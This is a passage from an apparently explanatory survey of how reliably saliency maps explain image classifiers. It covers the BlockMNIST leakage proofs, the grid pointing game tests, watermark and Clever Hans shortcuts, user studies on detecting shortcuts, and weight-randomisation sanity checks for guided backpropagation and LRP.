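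The version with the digit always on top supports this account. There, detecting digits at the bottom does not help the network classify the image, and the gradient no longer marks the pattern. These networks had learned to depend on the digit's position. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. This would explain why the gradient does not leak in this version, even though a convolutional network detects the same shapes everywhere in the image.

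They also considered whether the poor maps might be left over from the network's random initial weights. This is unlikely, because on four ordinary image datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

### A network that adds up five numbers

To prove that leakage can occur, Shah and colleagues simplified the images to rows of blocks. In the smallest version, an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and this sign is the label. All the other numbers are 0, so the last five carry no information about the label.

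Their theorem concerns a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Earlier work had shown that if the training of such a network converges, it ends at a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning that its scores are as far from the decision boundary as the size of the weights allows. Shah and colleagues found one classifier with this property. Apart from a constant factor, for the ten numbers it is

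f(x) = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

For s between −1 and 1, this is 2s. The network gets the right answer by adding up all five places, whichever one holds the signal. Since the output depends only on the sum, the gradient is the same for these five places and zero for the last five. If the signal is in the third place, the gradient marks the first, second, fourth and fifth just as strongly. The theorem extends this to longer blocks with a little noise. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way on the ten-number example.

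The proof applies to the plain gradient. Because the other four numbers here are 0, gradient×input would mark only the third place. Multiplying by the input doesn't solve the problem in BlockMNIST, because the lines of the pattern aren't black.

Adversarial training penalises the adding network heavily. If an attacker may change every number by 0.35, an input with +1 in the third place can have its sum reduced from 1 to 1 − 5·0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the answer. A network with a separate threshold for each place resists this attack:

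f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], summed over the first five places

After the same attack, the third place contributes 0.95 and the other four contribute −0.05 each, for a total of 0.75, so the answer is still right. On the original input, the units for the four empty places are switched off, so only the third place has a non-zero gradient. Shah and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that adversarial training leads to this network. They state the conjecture for changes close to 0.5, but it can't be quite right there, because with five places these exact weights fail above 0.4. A higher threshold would work and have the same effect on the gradient. In a network they trained against changes of 0.35, the gradient did highlight only the place with the signal.

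### Does the network use the pattern?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend only on the digit. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with integrated gradients in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, but they describe the same leakage as the network relying on the pattern.

Both descriptions can be partly right, because a score can change without changing the label, as with the overridden letter in TextBox. Maps in an appendix by Shah and colleagues suggest this. They tested integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers a small patch of the image and records how the output changes. All five marked the pattern in ordinary networks. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, so covering parts of the pattern must have changed the score at least a little. The colour therefore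 misleads readers if they take it to mean "this is why the network answered 0", but not if they take it to mean "changing this would change the score".

Yang and colleagues measured leakage as the length of the vector of integrated gradients scores in the null block, averaged over images. A value of 0 means no leakage.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12 |
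| adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 99.02 |
| adversarial, repeated attack | 2.313 | 98.97 |
| penalty on large gradients | 3.461 | 94.56 |
| Yang and colleagues' own penalty | 2.259 | 93.05 |

Even the stronger form of adversarial training removed only 37 per cent of the leakage, so the clean maps in Shah and colleagues' paper may overstate its effect. The penalty on large gradients made the network considerably more resistant to attacks but hardly reduced leakage, so Yang and colleagues infer that robustness alone isn't enough. Their measure has weaknesses, though. Positive and negative scores both increase it, even if their effects on the output cancel, and a network with smaller outputs overall gets a lower value.

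In the most recent repetition, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same starting value, 3.597. They then edited the network's weights so that an image with the pattern produced the same internal activity as a cleaned copy. With a single cleaned example, leakage fell to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17 to 99.03 per cent. The scores fell when the network's response to the pattern changed, which is further evidence that they reflected a real response.

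### The same contrast on photographs

Nobody knows which regions of ordinary photographs are relevant, so Shah and colleagues tested the gradient on them by retraining. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, blackened the rest and trained a new network on the result. They trained another network the same way, keeping only the pixels with the smallest gradients. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the large-gradient pixels should be more accurate.

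Shah and colleagues also retrained networks on photographs from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, keeping only the pixels with the largest or the smallest input gradients. For ordinary ResNets, the network retrained on the largest-gradient pixels was less accurate than the one retrained on the smallest whenever they kept fewer than about 40 per cent of the pixels. It was more accurate when the gradients came from adversarially trained networks. These results agree with BlockMNIST, and with the advantage of robust networks under the one-object rules in TextBox, but they are weaker evidence because a retrained network may use different features from the original one. Shah and colleagues name this as the main limitation.

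### Four photographs in a grid

Grids of photographs make a similar test possible on networks trained for ordinary use. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced one such test, the grid pointing game (GridPG), in 2021. An evaluator arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and computes a saliency map for one of the classes. The evaluator then measures the map's mass accuracy, treating that class's tile as the relevant region and ignoring negative scores. In a two-by-two grid, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The evaluator uses only photographs that the network classifies on their own with at least 99 per cent confidence, which should ensure that each tile contains little evidence for the other classes.

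The network processes the whole grid, so a dog in one tile can raise the score for a different breed shown in another tile. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows such a case and adds two versions of the test that restrict what each tile can influence.

DiFull passes each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own copy of the final classifier. The score for the class in the top left corner depends only on the top left tile, and the weights from the other three are effectively zero. This wiring determines the ground truth, whatever the network has learned. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners to detect methods that highlight every instance of a class.

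DiPart only partly disconnects the tiles, because the whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together and only the final classifiers are separate. Features near a tile's border can still contain information from the neighbouring tile, so a saliency map that highlights a little of that tile just across the border may be correct.

The 2022 experiments used two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven convolutional networks and adds LRP. Each method produced 2,000 maps per test.

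### Which methods mark disconnected tiles

Rao and colleagues applied every method at several depths in the network. A method applied at the input has to explain the whole network, while one applied at the last convolutional layer explains only the final classifier, and the evaluator enlarges its coarse map to the size of the image. Grad-CAM normally works at that layer and integrated gradients at the input, so the usual comparison gives Grad-CAM a much easier task.

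| Method | GridPG, input | GridPG, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | near chance | noisy, slightly better | near perfect |
| Gradient×input, integrated gradients | near chance | very good | near perfect |
| LRP, positive contributions only | high | high | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | below chance | very good | marks disconnected tiles |
| Occlusion | good for about half the grids | much better | near perfect, slightly lower at deeper layers |
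| RISE | poor | poor | marks disconnected tiles |

At the last layer, gradient×input and integrated gradients were about as good as Grad-CAM. Most of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from the layer where people apply it.

Grad-CAM fails on DiFull because it gives each channel of the last convolutional layer a single weight for the whole image. Each channel responds to some feature, such as fur, wherever it appears. Grad-CAM averages the channel's gradient over all positions and multiplies the whole channel by the result. If the gradients in the top left tile give the fur channel a high weight, fur in the bottom right tile is also highlighted, although that tile can't influence the score. RISE covers random parts of the image and computes each pixel's importance from the outputs obtained while that pixel was visible. A disconnected pixel therefore gains importance whenever it happens to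 be visible together with the tile that determines the score.

The gradient methods were certain to get near-perfect results. If all connections from a tile to the output are zero, the gradient in that tile is zero for the actual image, every noisy copy and every stage of the fade from black. DiFull therefore can't show whether these methods mark the right pixels inside the connected tile. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the test a coarse sanity check. DiFull also can't show whether a method omits one of two regions that matter together, because each score depends on only one tile.

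DiFull and BlockMNIST detect different faults. The BlockMNIST network is connected to the pattern, and its output responds to changes there. The DiFull network has no connection to the other tiles, so any highlighting on them comes from the method. A low score on GridPG could come from either the network or the method. Rao and colleagues found that many of the apparent failures on GridPG marked features in other tiles that the network might be using.

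### Positive scores that don't cancel

The poor results at the input may also be partly due to the measure, which discards each pixel's negative score before summing over a tile. Suppose the positive scores in the correct tile sum to 60 and the negative scores to −50, while in each of the other three tiles they sum to 49 and −50. Only the correct tile has a positive total, yet mass accuracy is 60/(60 + 3·49) = 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance.

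Rao and colleagues tried blurring the finished maps, which lets neighbouring scores of opposite sign cancel. With a blur window of 257 pixels on images 448 pixels wide, integrated gradients at the input of VGG19 did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. On two smaller networks, blurring the integrated gradients map also worked better than SmoothGrad's averaging and took much less computation. The noisy maps therefore contained at least some of the correct information, but at a coarser scale than single pixels.

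For gradient×input, blurring helped on VGG19 but hardly at all on ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspect that the cause is batch normalisation, which shifts the values inside the network so that they centre on zero. This makes the sign of a single contribution nearly arbitrary and moves part of the evidence into the biases, which gradient×input ignores. Blurring also stopped helping when they used a VGG network with batch normalisation.

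### How far LRP depends on its settings

LRP was the only gradient-based or propagation-based method that did well on GridPG at the input, but only with some settings. The relevant one is γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers. The γ rule replaces each weight wⱼₖ in the ε rule with wⱼₖ + γ·w⁺ⱼₖ, where w⁺ⱼₖ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the neuron ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) with both inputs at 1, the scores are:

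| γ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ε rule) | 3 | −2 |
| 0.01 | 2.94 | −1.94 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| infinite (the α1β0 rule) | 1 | 0 |

Rao and colleagues tested six values. LRP localised poorly with values up to 0.01, especially at the input. It localised well at all depths with higher values, including the commonly used 0.25.

They don't take this as proof that the maps are faithful. The ε rule already finds the correct tile at the last layer. If the layers below pass on little or no negative score, the signs from the last layer carry through to the pixels, which raises the GridPG score. The good result then mainly reflects the last layer, while the map leaves out the negative contributions in the layers below. In the minimum network, a rule of this kind gave one of two necessary patches a score of zero.

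LRP can also mark disconnected tiles. Rao and colleagues added a layer with two extra neurons to the DiFull version of VGG19. One sums all activity from the disconnected tiles, the other sums the same activity with a minus sign, and the next layer adds the two. They always cancel, so the network's outputs don't change. Suppose a neuron in that next layer receives 2 from its own tile, +10 from the first extra neuron and −10 from the second. The α1β0 rule ignores the −10 and assigns 10/12 of the score to tiles that have no influence. The ε rule would assign them equal positive and negative amounts, which cancel. In the experiment, nearly all the colour in the heatmaps moved to the disconnected tiles.

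Such a layer has to be built deliberately, but a trained network may contain milder versions of it. On some BlockMNIST images, LRP marked only the pattern when applied to an ordinary ResNet18. It still marked the pattern in a ResNet18 trained with the digit always on top and in an adversarially trained one, although the gradient and occlusion marked only the digit in both. If covering the pattern doesn't visibly change the score, LRP's colour there probably comes from the LRP rule.

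### Grids on vision transformers

Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work, and later studies have done only part of that work. *How to Probe* (2025) uses GridPG on two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs and includes explanation methods made for transformers. *DAVE* (2026) uses GridPG to compare a new method for transformers with gradient×input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and two adaptations of LRP. Neither study disconnects tiles from the output, so a low score could still come from the network or from the method.

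*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, but uses single photographs rather than composites. Its test is the ordinary pointing game, where the target is a box around the object and a random point hits it 61 per cent of the time. Whether a method beat that rate depended on the architecture, so the convolutional results of 2022 and 2023 may not hold for other architectures.

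DiFull would work on a transformer, since each tile can go through the network separately. DiPart would lose most of its meaning, because a standard vision transformer can combine any two parts of the image from the first layer on, whereas in a convolutional network information from a neighbouring tile reaches only a limited distance.

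## Watermarks, and whether a map shows what the model uses

Researchers deliberately added the irrelevant regions in BlockMNIST and the photograph grids, but the best-known success of saliency maps involves a region that got into a dataset by accident.

### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that computes statistics from small patches of an image and feeds them to a linear classifier. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

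On one photograph, the network's LRP map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked a photographer's tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images in the dataset carry such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost ten years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from the horse images, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified them as horses. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made practically no difference to the neural network's prediction or its map.

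A cue like this tag, which predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the task, is called a shortcut. It is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The famous example therefore isn't about a neural network, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a shortcut in the network. The network needed square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. They missed this when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with SpRAy, their program for grouping similar maps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

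### One watermark with three roles in training

A map could highlight a watermark because the classifier uses it, or just because it stands out. *Feature salience*, a February 2026 study from the group behind XAI-TRIS, tries to distinguish between these explanations by giving the same watermark different roles in training.

The images are 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and the watermark is a translucent logo with text near the top. In the "linked" training set, it appears on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the "balanced" set it appears on half of each, and in the "watermark-free" set it appears on none. The researchers trained 25 convolutional networks on each set. The table shows the percentage of the time that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

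| Networks | Linked test images | Balanced test images | Watermark-free test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Watermark-free | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The linked networks lost 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class, so they had learned to use it as a sign of a dog. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

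The study tests deconvnet, integrated gradients, two LRP rules (ε, and the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1) and Gradient SHAP, a randomised estimate of integrated gradients. It also includes two controls that do not use the network, a Laplace edge filter and the image's own pixel values. The researchers took the absolute values of all scores and divided the average score of a watermark pixel by the average over the whole image. The watermark covers 1,983 of the image's 16,384 pixels, or 12 per cent, so a ratio of 2 means that it has 24 per cent of the total score.

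These are the mean ratios for cat images with the watermark:

| Method | Linked networks | Balanced networks | Watermark-free networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Image itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

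For the same images without the watermark, the ratios lie between 0.97 and 1.24. Results are similar for dog images and for a watermark in a random position.

If the maps marked the watermark because the networks learned to use it as a sign of the class, the linked networks should have by far the highest ratios. If the maps marked it because it stands out, all the networks should have similar ratios. The linked networks did have higher ratios than the balanced ones, but the difference is too small for someone looking at a single map to tell which kind of network it came from. Among these two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image explains 61 to 70 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the networks' training explains 2 or 3 per cent.

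The highest ratios came from networks trained on images without the watermark. The researchers accept that unfamiliarity can contribute to a region's score, but they think the main cause is how much the region stands out.

### Does a network respond to a watermark it never learned?

The maps' high ratios for the watermark-free networks may be partly faithful, because the watermark seems to affect these networks' output. Their accuracy fell from 89.8% to 84.7% when most of the dogs and a few of the cats had a watermark, but only to 87.1% when it was equally common on both. This suggests that the unfamiliar pattern pushed their answers towards "cat" on average.

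The balanced networks show no such push in either direction. They may still use the watermark as a suppressor. If they do, the developer could not tell from a map that marks the watermark whether the network has learned that a watermark means "dog".

The signs of the scores might have helped answer that question. In a linked network, the watermark should count in favour of "dog", whereas in a balanced one its positive and negative scores might cancel. The study can't show whether they do, because the researchers removed the signs before adding up the scores.

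The results of their next test are harder to dismiss. They reversed the number code for brightness, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks, which were as accurate as the old ones. The pictures hadn't changed, but under Gradient SHAP and LRP's ε rule, the watermarked area now got a lower ratio than the same area without a watermark, for all three kinds of network. Integrated gradients also gave it a lower ratio for the linked and balanced networks. Deconvnet and the αβ rule still gave it a higher one.

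Suppose, for example, that a network multiplies a watermark pixel of brightness 0.8 by 1. Gradient×input and integrated gradients with a reference of 0 both give the pixel a score of 0.8. In the reversed code the pixel's value is 0.2, an equivalent network has a weight of −1, and the score is −0.2. The magnitude has dropped to a quarter, although both networks respond identically to the picture. For integrated gradients, the change comes from the method's familiar dependence on the reference image, since 0 now stands for white, but LRP has no reference image to adjust.

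### Brightening and darkening whole photographs

A watermark has sharp edges as well as bright pixels. To test brightness without adding edges, the researchers used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and gave the networks hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels. In the linked version, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. A baseline version had the same spread of lightness in every image.

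The linked networks scored 96.8 on test images like those they were trained on but only 64.3 on balanced ones, so they depended heavily on lightness. A network that has learned "dark means animal, bright means vehicle" should depend on the lightness channel in both dark and bright images. But for all three kinds of network, every method except deconvnet gave this channel a larger share of the score in brightened images and a smaller share in darkened ones.

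Deconvnet came closest to the right answer. Its share for lightness rose in both darkened and brightened images for the linked networks, and didn't change noticeably for the others. This success was surprising because Deconvnet did poorly on TextBox, and it didn't carry over to the watermark.

The experiments used small convolutional networks of one general design and the software's default settings. Other networks or tuned settings might give better results.

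### What is left of the horse finding

*Feature salience* argues that the horse tag became famous because LRP marked it and the tag turned out to be linked to the class. LRP also marks watermarks with no such link, so the edited images, not the map alone, proved that the classifier used the tag.

However, conspicuousness can't easily explain one result in the horse study. Both classifiers received the same tagged photograph, but only the Fisher vector classifier stopped detecting the horse when the tag was removed, and only its map highlighted the tag. If LRP highlighted whatever stands out, the neural network's map should have highlighted the tag too. The comparison isn't perfect, since Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. The tag was also a small line of text in a corner, while the watermark in the cat and dog images was a large logo.

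*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) gives further evidence that LRP responds to training. It describes networks trained to distinguish horses from zebras, each with a larger share of watermarked images than the last. For each network, the researchers ranked 12 image segments by their average LRP score over many images. When a quarter of the images were watermarked, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3, although accuracy had changed by only 3.6 per cent. At the highest share, the rank was about 1.5, and the network relied only on the watermark, classifying every image without one as a horse.

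These results conflict with the cat and dog study less than they may seem to, because the watermark there also received slightly more of the score in the linked networks than in the balanced ones. Averaging over many images and comparing networks with different training can reveal a difference too small to see in one map.

### Networks that have to use an artefact

In the cat and dog images, the animals also predict the label, so nobody knows how much of the score the watermark should get. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this uncertainty. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, which made the birds useless for predicting the label. Then they added an artefact to every image with a positive label: a watermark, a blurred edge region, a darkened centre, a stripe with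 shifted colours or a stripe of noisy pixels.

A network that does not use the artefact can do no better than chance, so one with near-perfect accuracy must rely on it almost entirely. For every image, with or without the artefact, the ground truth is the whole area where the artefact can appear, because its absence also reveals the label.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70 of them reached an accuracy above 95 per cent. At that accuracy, almost all of a map's score should fall inside the artefact's area. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP) achieved this consistently. Gradient SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent of the score in areas that covered 40 per cent of the image. A map with an even score across the image would have put 40 per cent there.

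The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, the same weakness that TextBox has with missing objects. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the score should also rise. Only Gradient SHAP with the watermark clearly showed this increase.

The same combination was the only one that consistently assigned more of the score to more visible artefacts. But developers need the map most for faint artefacts, since they can see the obvious ones without it.

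In another experiment, the birds regained some of their value. Each label stayed correct with probability r, so a network that looked only at the bird could be right at most that often. The Shapley value then gives a lower limit for the artefact's share. Accuracy starts at 0.5 for guessing and ends near 1. The artefact adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes after the bird:

artefact's share ≥ ½[0.5 + (1 − r)] / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

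With r = 0.7, the artefact should get at least 80 per cent of the score. As expected, the share that Gradient SHAP gave the watermark fell clearly as r increased. The shares it gave the other artefacts showed no such trend, even though the method is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that a developer do a "dry run" before examining her real network. She trains a separate network that is certain to use a known feature, then checks that her chosen method highlights that feature.

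### Would a user notice the shortcut?

A map helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion from it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested both maps and readers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They placed birds on a sky background and dogs in a bamboo forest, then trained a network on these images. Shown the backgrounds without animals, the network gave 97 per cent of them the label of the animal they had been paired with, and the maps from most of the 15 methods attributed much of the score to the background.

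Zhou and colleagues dispute the ground truth in this test. They found that a network trained on these images can also be accurate with the animals alone, so a correct map might mark the animals as well as the background.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, then answered whether they would recommend the classifier for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

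| Map | Median rating, normal classifier | Median rating, classifier using the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most of the testers noticed that the faulty classifier's maps didn't highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, counts the background result as an improvement with relatively weak effects.

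In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned to shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag, pattern or blur to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as using the shortcut if more than 85 per cent of its answers changed to the linked class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

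They then compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
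| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they marked it almost as much when the network didn't. On the dog images, the gradient maps of normal networks were even closer to the ideal than those of networks that used the tag. This finding came four years before the similar 2026 result, with a stricter check of what each network does. All four methods failed on the blurred background, whichever comparison Adebayo and colleagues used.

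They also considered a user whose test images don't contain the tag. For all methods except guided backpropagation, the maps of normal and faulty networks then differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a user with one network has no other map to compare, and even two normal networks can produce different maps.

A second user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the classifiers might use shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the study covered TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user names, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table gives median ratings on the same scale as before.

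| Participants saw | Normal, not warned | Shortcut, not warned | Normal, warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, so participants doubted it but didn't reject it. Only participants who had a warning and used TCAV rejected it. TCAV needs the user to name the concept, so it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

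*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing all types of explanation at this task and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some methods may be effective for unknown shortcuts.

### Using the map as a lead

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of these results and still use the maps to choose which regions to test. If a map highlights a region, a developer can remove or alter that region and see whether the output changes. If the map was wrong, the developer loses only the time spent editing images.

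The horse tag and the aeroplane padding are the best evidence for this use, because in both cases the maps led to a shortcut that nobody had suspected and an edit confirmed it. We can't estimate from two successes how often maps produce such leads, or how many false leads come with them. Adebayo and colleagues support a narrower use, which is checking a visible signal that a developer already suspects. She should compute maps for images that contain the signal, and for the class she thinks it is linked to. She would still need the edit, because the maps strongly marked the tag even in their normal networks.

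Edits also distinguish the linked cat and dog networks from the balanced ones much better than maps do. Changing which images had the watermark made the linked networks clearly worse but not the balanced ones. Where possible, an edit should be tested in both directions, by removing the feature from some images and adding it to others, as was done with the horse tag. Removing something can damage an image in other ways, but such damage is unlikely to make a network classify a car as a horse.

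The approach fails if the map doesn't show the developer what to edit. When the network relies on a blurred background or a missing object, the map may not visibly highlight it. A map can also look as expected when the network uses a shortcut inside the object.

Recent work tries to find better clues to shortcuts by comparing networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and ranks the regions by their average score over a whole dataset. It does this for the network under test, for one trained on balanced data and for one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. A region that merely stands out should rank high for the balanced network too, so developers can discount it. They still have to know which attribute to look for and have it recorded for the training images.

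## Maps that barely change when the last layers are replaced

Comparing the maps of differently trained networks can reveal whether a region merely stands out. A more drastic test is to destroy what a network has learned and check whether its maps change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. They started at the last layer, which turns the network's internal signals into class scores, and worked down to the first. After each step, they compared the new map of an image with the original.

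A map that explains a class score should change as soon as the last layer is randomized, because the score is then meaningless. An edge filter would give the same picture however many layers were randomized, because it doesn't use the network.

In a second test, a new network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can't have learned what generally distinguishes a 0 from a 1, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

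"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of its largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, in 17 steps. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. In the label test, which compares networks trained on true and shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's map of a digit changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

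For integrated gradients and gradient×input, the rank correlation between the old and new maps with signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high with absolute values. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps. Both methods multiply by the input, and even random numbers multiplied by a picture look somewhat like the picture. The same multiplication gave these methods an advantage on TextBox's black background.

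*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) corrects the result for guided backpropagation. A bug in the earlier code kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In the paper's own implementation, the maps depend on the early layers but still don't change when only the last layer is random.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains this with a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer, which slides many small filters over the image, followed by ReLUs and a layer that computes class scores. Each filter multiplies the pixels of a patch by its weights and adds up the results. The ReLU lets the sum through only if it is positive, so a patch activates only the filters that partly resemble it.

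If a patch of two pixels has the values (3, 0), only the first two of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) respond to it. Their sum is (2, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up responding filters in this way. It leaves out those with a negative weight for the chosen class, which in a random network are a random half of them. With hundreds of filters, the sum of the rest still resembles the patch, whichever class the user chooses.

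The plain gradient also includes the filters with negative class weights. If the two responding filters have class weights of 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the image, while the gradient is random noise. Deconvnet also gives noise in this network, because it doesn't use information about which ReLUs were on. It begins to reproduce the image once the network contains max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a small area and so reveals which filters responded.

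The effect requires small filters. A fully connected layer, in which every unit takes the whole image as input, gave a worse picture with 70,000 units than a convolutional layer did with 64 filters.

When a network is trained, guided backpropagation and deconvnet redraw only part of the image. The network's first filters respond mainly to edges, so uniform areas drop out, and later convolutional layers filter out more. The resulting map is a clean drawing of the object, with little information about the class. In VGG-16, the drawing looked almost the same whether the layers above the convolutional ones had trained or random weights. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than the maps from guided backpropagation or deconvnet. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it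 as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

### Repeated multiplication leads to one direction

Sixt and colleagues tested more methods and found the same fault in several versions of LRP and in deep Taylor decomposition. These methods don't redraw the image as guided backpropagation does, so the fault must have a different cause.

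To pass scores down through one layer, LRP multiplies them by a matrix, a table that contains the share each lower neuron gets from each upper neuron. Under the α1β0 rule, none of these shares is negative. Passing scores through several layers means multiplying by several such matrices. Suppose every layer has the matrix

[[2, 1], [1, 2]]

and the image contains a cat and a dog. To explain the class "cat", the calculation starts with (1, 0), and for "dog" it starts with (0, 1). The two numbers at the bottom are the scores of the cat's region and the dog's region.

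| Multiplications | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Cat's share of the "cat" map, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 66.7 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 55.6 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 51.9 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 50.6 |
| 5 | (122, 121) | (121, 122) | 50.2 |

Dividing the matrix by 3 turns its entries into shares that add up to 1, as the α1β0 rule requires. The scores then add up to 1 in every layer, so completeness holds exactly even though the two maps are nearly identical.

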